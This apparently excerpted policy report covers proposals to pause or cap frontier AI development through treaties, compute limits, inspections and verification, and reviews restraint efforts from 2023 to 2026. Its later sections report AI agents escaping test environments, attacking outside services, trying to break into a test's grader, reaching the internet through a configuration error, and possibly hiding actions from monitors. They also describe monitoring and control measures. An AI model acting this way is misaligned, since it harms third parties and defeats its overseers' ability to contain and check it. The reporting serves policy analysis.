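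The last reply seems the strongest, because if frightened governments will consider sabotage anyway, it is better for them to discuss it beforehand. But the proposed warning line is less clear than it looks. Developers can hand over research to AI gradually, and an outsider would struggle to tell when human researchers were no longer needed.

More rivals make this harder. MAIM gives every state capable of sabotage a veto, so the most alarmed government decides for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If each of five such states had a 2 percent chance each year of attacking by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken attack within ten years would be 64 percent. MAIM also does little about a small project that nobody has noticed. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a separate policy for terrorists and rogue states, which is to keep chips and model parameters away from them.

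Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, keep up with each other's progress, and prepare their societies to withstand accidents and misuse. He assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small and uneven steps, so neither side gains absolute power at any single moment. If he is wrong, the plan would do little against a sudden leap. The plan is also not a preventive strategy, and part of it would make prevention harder. He suggests hiding, dispersing and hardening American AI facilities to protect them from attack, which would make it harder for inspectors to count chips under any later agreement to limit them.

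### Reducing the reasons to attack

A rival might also decide not to attack if it did not expect the winner to destroy it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could convince other governments that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could do so easily. They doubt that AI would give any country such power, but fear alone could prompt an attack. Other governments may also assume that American companies work for the state. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated this as a sign of American state power.

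Washington could make breaking its word more damaging to itself, for example by staking its reputation on public promises. Patell and Guest explain why this may not be enough. A penalty that seems large today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made far more powerful, and the people who made the promise might change their minds or leave office. An aggressive government would also be happy to make the same promises and break them once it dominated. Patell and Guest therefore also look for "foreclosure guarantees", measures that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to use its advantage in this way. Some of these depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

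They are more hopeful when the rival is unsure. Suppose a government sees a 40 percent chance that AI can give anyone decisive power, a 50 percent chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would then use it to destroy its rivals. Multiplying these gives a 10 percent danger. If American promises lowered the last figure to 20 percent, the danger would fall to 4 percent. A government willing to risk war over a 10 percent danger might not do so over a 4 percent one. The promises would not have to last forever if the rival expected to catch up eventually.

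American restraint reduces only the fear of being conquered. A government that fears the United States will lose control of its AI would still have a reason to attack, however good American intentions are. Patell and Guest present restraint as one option to weigh against others, such as not building superintelligence at all. Restraint could also make a joint halt harder to negotiate. In the Plan A game, China accepted a pause largely because it expected to lose the race and feared what would follow. If China felt safe from American power, it would have less reason to agree.

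## How long an international limit on computing power would hold

An international limit on computing power would hold back everyone, including the governments that agreed to it, whereas export controls, sabotage and air strikes hold back one rival at a time. Governments may never agree to such a limit, for the reasons identified in the game-theoretic models. Even if they did and everyone obeyed it, algorithmic progress would make the limit less effective over time.

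### A treaty built around chips

The most detailed design is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that Yudkowsky helped found, and they want a halt that could last for decades. Their draft forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show its code and data to an international technical body, use only approved methods, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission.

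This is a low limit, a hundredth of the threshold in California and New York law. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, used about three times as much. Scher and colleagues chose it because nobody knows how much computing power is dangerous, and because better methods will make models of any given size more capable before an agreement takes effect. Developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not use more than 10^23 FLOP to retrain one.

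The limit on training depends on controlling the chips. Anyone who owned chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a declared facility and let inspectors monitor them. Owners could still use the chips to run existing models. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every such cluster, and inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to the data centre. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

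The draft also bans research that would let people do more with fewer chips. That includes research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many sites, and better AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would stay legal.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other states. Countries outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them, but they could rent monitored chips in member states. If any country, member or not, was working towards superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage the project, and as a last resort bomb it. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters.

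The rule on surprise inspections looks like a serious weakness. Every member of the Executive Council has to approve an inspection of a suspected site, so China or the United States could block one on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious but, as in Iraq, would not prove cheating.

Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. They concede that governments lack the will to do this, and suggest starting with hotlines, information exchanges about data centres, and joint research on verification.

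### Slowing down instead of stopping

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out Plan A, the less drastic scenario behind one of the strategy games. Plan A is a recommendation written as a story, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They declare their computing power, stop all new training while they negotiate, and then let it resume under joint supervision. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this an arms control deal, under which each country could take its time over safety without worrying that the other was cutting corners.

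The planners think people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), so Plan A is openly a tactical delay. They also considered a complete and permanent pause, Plan S, but rejected it. *Executive summary*, by hardlyworking1, gives their reasons. They expect such a pause to collapse within a few years or decades, after which the race would resume, perhaps between governments on worse terms. The longer the pause lasted, the greater the chance that somebody would secretly build a superintelligence.

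Letting supervised work continue would also reduce the advantage a secret project could gain. A secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little if supervised developers were far ahead of it, but it might lead the world if everyone else had stopped. But the supervised developers would themselves be moving towards superintelligence, so researchers would have to learn to control it by a more or less fixed date.

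Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose monitoring developers more closely by having the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. Both authors are researchers at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, and he suggested the idea to them. The inspectors could question employees, examine the hardware, and read (but not alter) internal messages, code, work logs and records of what the chips were doing. Most AI companies already record much of this for their own use, and AI systems could help inspectors search it.

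Inspectors with this much access could enforce rules that can't be written as a FLOP limit. They could check that no AI system was designing its successor without human involvement, or that a company was training its model to be better at medicine and not at general reasoning. These rules would also stay effective longer than a FLOP limit, since an inspector who understands a project can see that it is dangerous even if it uses few chips.

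The obvious objection to whole-lab inspection is that the inspectors would learn trade secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that AI companies can't keep their secrets from a determined government anyway, because employees change jobs, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on company chat systems. But if secrets leak that easily, a hidden project would get them too and benefit from every discovery in the inspected companies. Whole-lab inspection therefore depends on finding hidden projects, which Choussat and Khoja plan to do by tracking chips.

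### What inspectors could see

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by scientific advisers at the UN, calls computing power one of the most promising things to monitor, partly because frontier AI requires it. Monitoring could start most easily at the factory. TSMC has a near-monopoly on making the leading chips, two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. A secret rival to this industry would be very hard to build. Inspectors could count the new chips, compare the total with sales records and declarations, and investigate any shortfall.

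Large data centres are visible too. One H100 draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city. It needs transmission lines and substations, and gives off heat that satellites can detect. But smaller clusters are less likely to be found. Scher and colleagues give rough estimates of the odds of finding clusters of different sizes, and calculate how long each would take to reach the 10^24 limit if used efficiently.

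| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |

The middle rows are the worrying ones because a cluster of 1,000 chips could break the limit in under two weeks, and inspectors might not be able to find it. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, interviews and whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers asylum. They would also have to account for chips that have already disappeared from the records, including several hundred thousand that smugglers probably took into China.

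Once inspectors have found a data centre, they must work out what it is doing. Training currently requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so restricting a data centre to slow cables could make training impractical. Inspectors could also measure power use, or rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the results match. They would have to do much of this in person at first. Chips that report on their own use would be less intrusive, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-equipped government. Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take another two to five years of development.

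Checking what people do with finished models is harder. A data centre that runs an AI assistant for office workers may look much like one where the same AI is doing forbidden research. MIRI also points out that AI capabilities are advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them, so even inspectors with full access might misjudge how dangerous a model is. Nobody can monitor every copy of an open-weight model downloaded before the agreement.

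Research is even harder to see, though governments could interview many of the researchers at the leading AI companies and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that these companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. A few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

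The Plan A team estimates with 80 percent confidence that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. They stress that they remain very uncertain and that members of the team had different intuitions.

Even a leak that small would involve many chips. The world had around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, and 0.1 percent of that is 20,000. At the 40 percent efficiency assumed earlier, those chips would pass 10^24 FLOP in a day and a half. In one version of the Plan A story, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of 200 million in early 2029. In 100 days, it could complete a run 1,700 times the size Scher and colleagues would allow.

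In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Plan A needs declarations and new monitoring equipment for about 99 percent of the world's AI computing power, and that many of the necessary systems don't exist yet. The project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or behind schedule. Friedman adds that even with verification, each side must still trust the inspectors, the monitoring hardware and the people who settle disputes.

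### How a cap wears out

Suppose governments cap training runs at C, and a dangerous capability currently takes k times as much computing power, or kC. Better methods divide the amount needed by g each year. After t years it is kC/g^t, and the cap stops working when this has fallen to C. That happens when g^t = k, so the cap holds for

t = ln k / ln g years.

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Carlsmith's estimate of how long a rogue developer would need to catch up uses the same arithmetic. The table gives the number of years for several values of k and g.

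| Yearly fall in the computing power needed (g) | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 16 times | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Nobody knows k, the computation superintelligence would currently take divided by the cap. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP, k is 100 if superintelligence would take 10^26 FLOP, and 10,000 if it would take 10^28. The time a cap holds grows with the logarithm of k, so a much stricter cap gains only a little more time. Cutting the cap to a tenth adds 2.1 years if g, the factor by which the computation needed falls each year, is 3, and about seven months if g is 60.

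A government that cheats is limited less by the legal cap than by the largest training run it could finish in secret. With 20,000 hidden chips, it could do a run of about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If superintelligence would currently take 10^28 FLOP, and that requirement falls threefold each year (g = 3), a developer that obeys the cap could not build it for 8.4 years, but the cheating government could in 3.4. Finding hidden chips could therefore gain more time than tightening the rules for developers who obey them.

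The formula assumes steady progress, but progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Another jump like that could come with little warning. A completely different approach to AI might need so little computing power that the cap would never constrain it.

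### Why estimates of progress differ

The rate of 3 comes from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues that Carlsmith also used. They measured how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. Their range of uncertainty corresponds to a yearly factor of 1.8 to 5.3. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and other researchers combined many tests of ability into one scale and got a higher rate of about 6.

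The rates of 16 and 60 come from an informal analysis posted in December 2025 by Aaron Scher, the draft agreement's first-named author. For each level of performance on a combined test, he looked at how quickly the smallest amount of training compute that reached it fell between 2023 and 2025. The median rate was 16, and the average weighted by his confidence in each rate was 60. He warned that the analysis was quick and might contain major mistakes.

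These researchers measured different things. A model learns to predict text in its first and longest stage of training. Test scores also reflect later stages, where developers have recently made large gains, for example by training models to reason through a problem before answering. Some developers also tune their models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. The choice of models matters too, because some improvements save a great deal of computing power in large training runs but very little in small ones.

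Much of the gap probably comes from copying. Scher measured how little computing power a developer needs to reach a level that another has already reached, and a developer in that position can train a small model on the answers of a larger one. The high rates therefore help estimate how soon a model below the cap could match the best models of 2026, which people would still be using. They are less useful for estimating how soon one could reach superintelligence, because no developer would have a superintelligence to copy. After a halt, permitted models might improve quickly until they approached the best existing ones, and then more slowly, at roughly the rate of 3 or 6.

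A developer could also take an open-weight model trained before the agreement and improve it, which might need far less computing power than training a new one. This is why the draft has a separate, stricter limit for retraining old models. That limit would be hard to enforce, since the models are already widespread and 100 hidden chips could reach it in about twelve days.

### Keeping the cap ahead of research

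The parties could lower the cap each year as methods improved. To offset progress at g = 3, they would have to cut it to a third every year, so a cap of 10^24 would reach 10^22 after about four years. They would also have to look for smaller and smaller clusters, because the 16-chip limit would fall to about five chips after one year and to a single chip after two and a half. Scher and colleagues recognize that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

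Before then, politics could keep the cap from being lowered for long. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can lower it immediately, but only for 30 days. The United States and China must both approve a longer reduction. Either government could refuse if it wanted larger models for its own companies, and the old cap would then apply while methods kept improving.

A cap would also slow research, as Carlsmith expects of any halt, and companies would have less reason to pay for methods they couldn't use. If g fell from 3 to 1.5, a cap with k = 100 would hold for 11 years instead of four. But AI systems that do research might raise g again, and the draft would let people keep running them. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing systems were not yet capable enough for this to matter much, but that judgement soon became dated. The AI company employees who called for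 tools to pace development were referring to automated AI development in particular.

Banning the research itself would do the most, if the ban worked. Let f be the share of yearly progress, measured on the logarithmic scale, that the ban prevents. The cap then holds for

t = ln k / ((1 − f) ln g).

With k = 100 and g = 3, a ban that stopped half of all progress would double how long the cap holds, to 8.4 years, and one that stopped 90 percent would extend it to 42 years. To hold that long, the ban would have to stop big discoveries as well as small ones. If somebody found one improvement as large as the transformer on the first day, the cap would hold for 24 years instead of 42.

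Nobody knows what f would be. Most researchers want a legal job and a good reputation, so a law would probably stop most organized work. It would also stop most publishing, which would keep a discovery in one country from helping a secret project in another. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors check that permitted training runs use only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be a sign of forbidden research. These checks would catch careless violators but not a secret laboratory, which wouldn't submit its training runs for approval.

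### The leap after a pause

The size of the overhang after a halt depends on how fast chips and methods improve during it. If the stock of chips grows by a factor of h each year and methods improve by a factor of g, then after n years a developer with the same share of the world's chips could train a model with (hg)^n times as much effective computing power as before.

In the Plan A story, computing power grows from around 20 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 200 million in early 2029, which implies that h is about 2.4. If a halt lasted three years, chip production continued at this pace, and restrictions held g down to 1.5, the first model after the halt could use about 47 times as much effective computing power as the last one before it. If factories made only enough chips to replace old ones, the factor would be 3.4.

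The leap could be larger if a frightened government pooled its country's chips. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* considers a national project with about 27 million H100-equivalents. Such a project could do a training run of around 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days if it could get enough electricity. That run would be 300,000 times the cap in the draft agreement, and at g = 3, better methods would take more than eleven years to make an equal difference.

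Plan A would deliberately make this problem worse. It calls for supervised developers to progress mainly by using more chips, because a secret project can steal a better method more easily than a data centre. This would create a huge stock of chips that the rules kept away from dangerous research. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI might improve, has compared the additional chips to dry tinder. If the agreement broke down, governments could quickly use them for the research it had forbidden.

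The draft agreement would instead let the Executive Council limit chip production to replacements and a modest expansion. AI chips typically last only a few years, so the stock could not grow much. But the existing chips would remain, so the "breakout time", the time a government would need to build a superintelligence after deciding to break the rules, would be short. A campus with the computing power of 500,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in six days, so requiring a year's notice of withdrawal would offer little protection.

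Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and the factories as well. A country that wanted to break out might then need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. Scher and colleagues decided against this because the chips have many other uses and because they think inspectors could keep track of them. They mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, but leave them out of the draft. The switches would be the best protection against a sudden withdrawal, but probably the hardest provision for either government to accept.

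If the halt ended by agreement, the parties could raise the cap in small steps and test the models at each one. A sudden jump is mainly a danger if the agreement collapses, because nobody would then be patient enough to go step by step. The value of a cap therefore depends on how it ends as well as how long it lasts. A halt that collapsed after ten years, when ten years' worth of unused chips had piled up, could leave the world in more danger than one that ended on schedule after five.

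### The price of a long halt

To keep a halt going for decades, governments would have to watch a lot of people. Under the draft, they would monitor where former AI researchers worked and punish anyone who taught or published forbidden methods. The draft also presumes that any unauthorized training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. American courts have never settled whether the government may classify information that private citizens discovered themselves. The question came up in 1979, when the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case.

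The agreement would also concentrate power. The United States and China would decide for every country which research was legal, and could authorize attacks on countries that had never signed. Smaller states might reasonably ask what would stop the two governments from using the rules to protect their own companies. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, objects that Plan A doesn't specify how its parties would make decisions.

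Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the alternative is worse. They expect that without an agreement, a private company would build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the company managed to control it, perhaps one to ten people would have more power than any government in history. They add that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict nuclear secrets, and that countries could limit the new powers by law.

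This is a good answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon. It is much weaker for someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away or the danger is exaggerated, because that person sees a guaranteed loss of freedom now in exchange for protection from something that may never happen. Some critics of Plan A think this way. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity.

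Other advocates argue that the surveillance would be narrower than people imagine. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that frontier training needs specialized chips that hardly anyone has at home. The largest successful training run spread across separate sites has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it too used specialized chips. The Plan A team estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. Nobody could organize that in secret, so there would be no need to monitor people's laptops.

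That is convincing for the first few years, but the estimated share of devices needed falls over time. At g = 3, the same model would need about 0.1 percent of the world's devices after four years and 0.001 percent after eight. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers or accept the risk, unless they had already stopped most of the research. A research ban can spare millions of computer owners from surveillance, but it requires monitoring thousands of researchers for as long as it lasts.

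An international limit on computing power might last longer than it should. The draft suggests ending the halt once researchers have a several-year record of solving safety problems and broadly agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. The United States and China would both have to agree that this had happened, so either government could keep refusing if it was comfortable with the arrangement or expected to lose a new race.

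## What happened when AI firms and governments tried restraint, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, AI developers and governments have had several chances to restrain themselves, usually when others asked them to. In 2026, two companies also stopped parts of their own work after their models broke into other organizations' computers.

### Two open letters

In an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research.

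No laboratory announced a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he criticized the letter. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Musk had registered his AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared, and three researchers founded Mistral in Paris a month after the letter.

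Nobody released a model clearly better than GPT-4 within the six months, but that is not evidence that the laboratories complied. A frontier model takes many months to train and test, so a pause in training affects releases much later, if at all.

Governments did not impose a moratorium either. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that acknowledged AI could cause serious harm but did not require anyone to stop. The following May in Seoul, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, so this is the closest thing to a joint promise to stop. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them.

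The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The 2023 letter had called for a pause of fixed length, but the Statement's conditions might never be met. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Prince Harry and the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon. The heads of the leading AI companies did not. Within two months, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new flagship model.

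The Statement's success is hard to judge, because nobody claimed to have built a superintelligence in those months and a developer could have released all three models without violating the prohibition. To be testable, the Statement would have had to include a definition of which training runs counted as steps towards superintelligence.

### A promise withdrawn

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The promise did not depend on what anyone else did. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

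The game-theoretic models would predict this. In Roussel and colleagues' model, two equal states need much less fear of losing control to join a mutual pause than either would need to pause alone. When Anthropic was a smaller company with less to lose, it promised to pause alone. It withdrew the promise once several rivals were close behind, before it had sacrificed very much to keep it.

But the written policy was a poor guide to what Anthropic did. It held back its new Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later estimated on social media that this had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Holding back a finished model is a smaller sacrifice than halting training, since the developer can keep using it. Still, the delay lasted longer than any of the stops in training that summer.

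Tech Trenches, a software engineer's blog, also recalls Anthropic's pledge from that June to slow down if every rival did the same. The blog said the company would never have to keep the pledge, because at least one rival would always refuse. Conditional promises do carry that risk, but any moratorium among competitors would have to consist of them.

### OpenAI stops parts of its training

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a controlled test of hacking skill and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Nobody had asked them to attack these targets. Some of them also tried to break into the program grading the test.

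OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then examined each type of work before letting it resume. On 7 August it determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be capable enough at hacking to reach "Critical", the highest level in its safety rules.

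On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. This produces much of a modern model's skill at long tasks, but it also gives the model the most opportunity to learn to cheat. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold longer, until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Smaller training runs, customer products and most other research continued throughout.

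OpenAI said that the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring is a continuing burden that takes about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models being watched. Detectors now examine the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI systems for investigation. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false, they are supposed to stop the work.

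On 3 September, less than eight weeks after the attack, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers. The pause had improved security, which was its stated purpose, but the company did not abandon the model that worried it or delay it for long.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests. A month later, it said it had halted cyber tests run by outside companies and had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

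### Eleven days in September

OpenAI's next pause was broader but shorter. On 20 September, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained it and paused training of its most capable models, along with most other work in which those models could use tools.

OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted environments, and some succeeded. The agents found unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had found and barred internet access, and training resumed on 1 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company said the agents found no easy way to reach the internet undetected by its monitors,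 according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Only OpenAI decided that this was good enough. In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that test AI safety, reported on a trial review they had done earlier in the year of OpenAI's systems. They had found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

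Around the same time, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. Shelving the model kept it off the market but did not stop OpenAI from learning how to build a more capable one. Musk had said earlier that month that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a release helps a great deal if the main danger is misuse by customers. It helps less if the main danger is an AI escaping from its developer, as happened in July, because the model is already dangerous during training.

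### A plan in three steps

The employees' statement that Leicht and Singer describe, "Pacing the Frontier", dates from July. The signatories wanted companies to be able to slow down together and check that the others were doing so, but they did not ask their employers to stop.

Amodei borrowed the phrase for an essay on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), in which he gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take control of computers across the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

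He thinks the 2023 letter made little sense at the time. The models of that time had little ability to deceive people or attack computers, so studying their alignment was like studying bacteria to learn human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well. His argument supports saving a pause until dangerous systems exist, and he believes they nearly do now.

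His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety rules, and they report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
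3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, while guarding against secret violations.

For the second step, Amodei suggests checkpoints at certain levels of ability, where a developer would have to produce evidence of particular safety properties before advancing a model further or selling it, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. The companies would need government help, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law. Leicht and Singer note that the president might even be able to use that law to block them. Amodei also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he wants tighter controls on chips and better protection against theft of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI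 development*.

The first step made the most progress because a company can take it alone, but only the second and third steps would slow anyone down. Anthropic committed to the first step in the essay, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and practices, and embedded evaluators were at work by the end of November. Musk replied to the essay, "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. But neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out.

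### A delay without an accident

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The summer's stops in training had all followed alarming behaviour by the company's own models, but he said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted this delay. Anthropic had used the time to move staff to security work, and they had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

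In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it is possible to build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The essay proposes that Congress pass a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a general way to pace frontier AI development. The speed limit is the most concrete. A developer that trains a new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it in research on more capable models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, with an exemption for safety research.

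Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, was appalled at how short this is. He had responded to the first essay by comparing AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had accused Amodei of proposing to slow to 50 when the driver should stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revises the 50 to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Anthropic's models between the start of rapid self-improvement and extreme danger.

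On that supposition, six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days total 12 to 18 months, which is close to the year or two that Amodei says would make a large difference. So the rule he wants from Congress might achieve his goal, but the one Anthropic has adopted would not. Both totals are upper limits, because the previous model can keep doing research during each wait. If it is nearly as good as the new one, the wait delays research very little.

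### What rivals released meanwhile

When one developer stopped, the others kept releasing models. The table lists notable releases from the periods covered by the two open letters and by the main stops of 2026. The dates for August and September 2026 come from reports by Bloomberg, Reuters and other news outlets. A dash means the table lists no release, though there may have been one.

| Period | What people asked to stop, or what stopped | United States | China | Europe |
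|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to September 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4 (open letter) | PaLM 2 (Google), Claude 2 (Anthropic), Llama 2 (Meta) | Ernie 3.5 (Baidu), Qwen-7B (Alibaba) | Mistral's first model, five days after the six months ended |
| Late October to December 2025 | Development of superintelligence (Statement) | Gemini 3 Pro (Google), Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic), GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot), DeepSeek-V3.2 | Mistral Large 3 |
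| 20 July to 28 August 2026 | Parts of OpenAI's training | Muse Glimmer (Meta), Grok 4.6 (xAI) | Test version of V4 Flash (DeepSeek) | — |
| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | Training of OpenAI's most capable models | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), Gemini 4 Argon (Google, restricted access) | MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | — |
| November 2026 | Anthropic's next pretraining run | Gemini 4 Neon (Google), GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI, approved customers only) | An open-weight model (Baidu) | — |

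Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A Google manager had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models on 9 November, around the time pretraining of the next model would have started.

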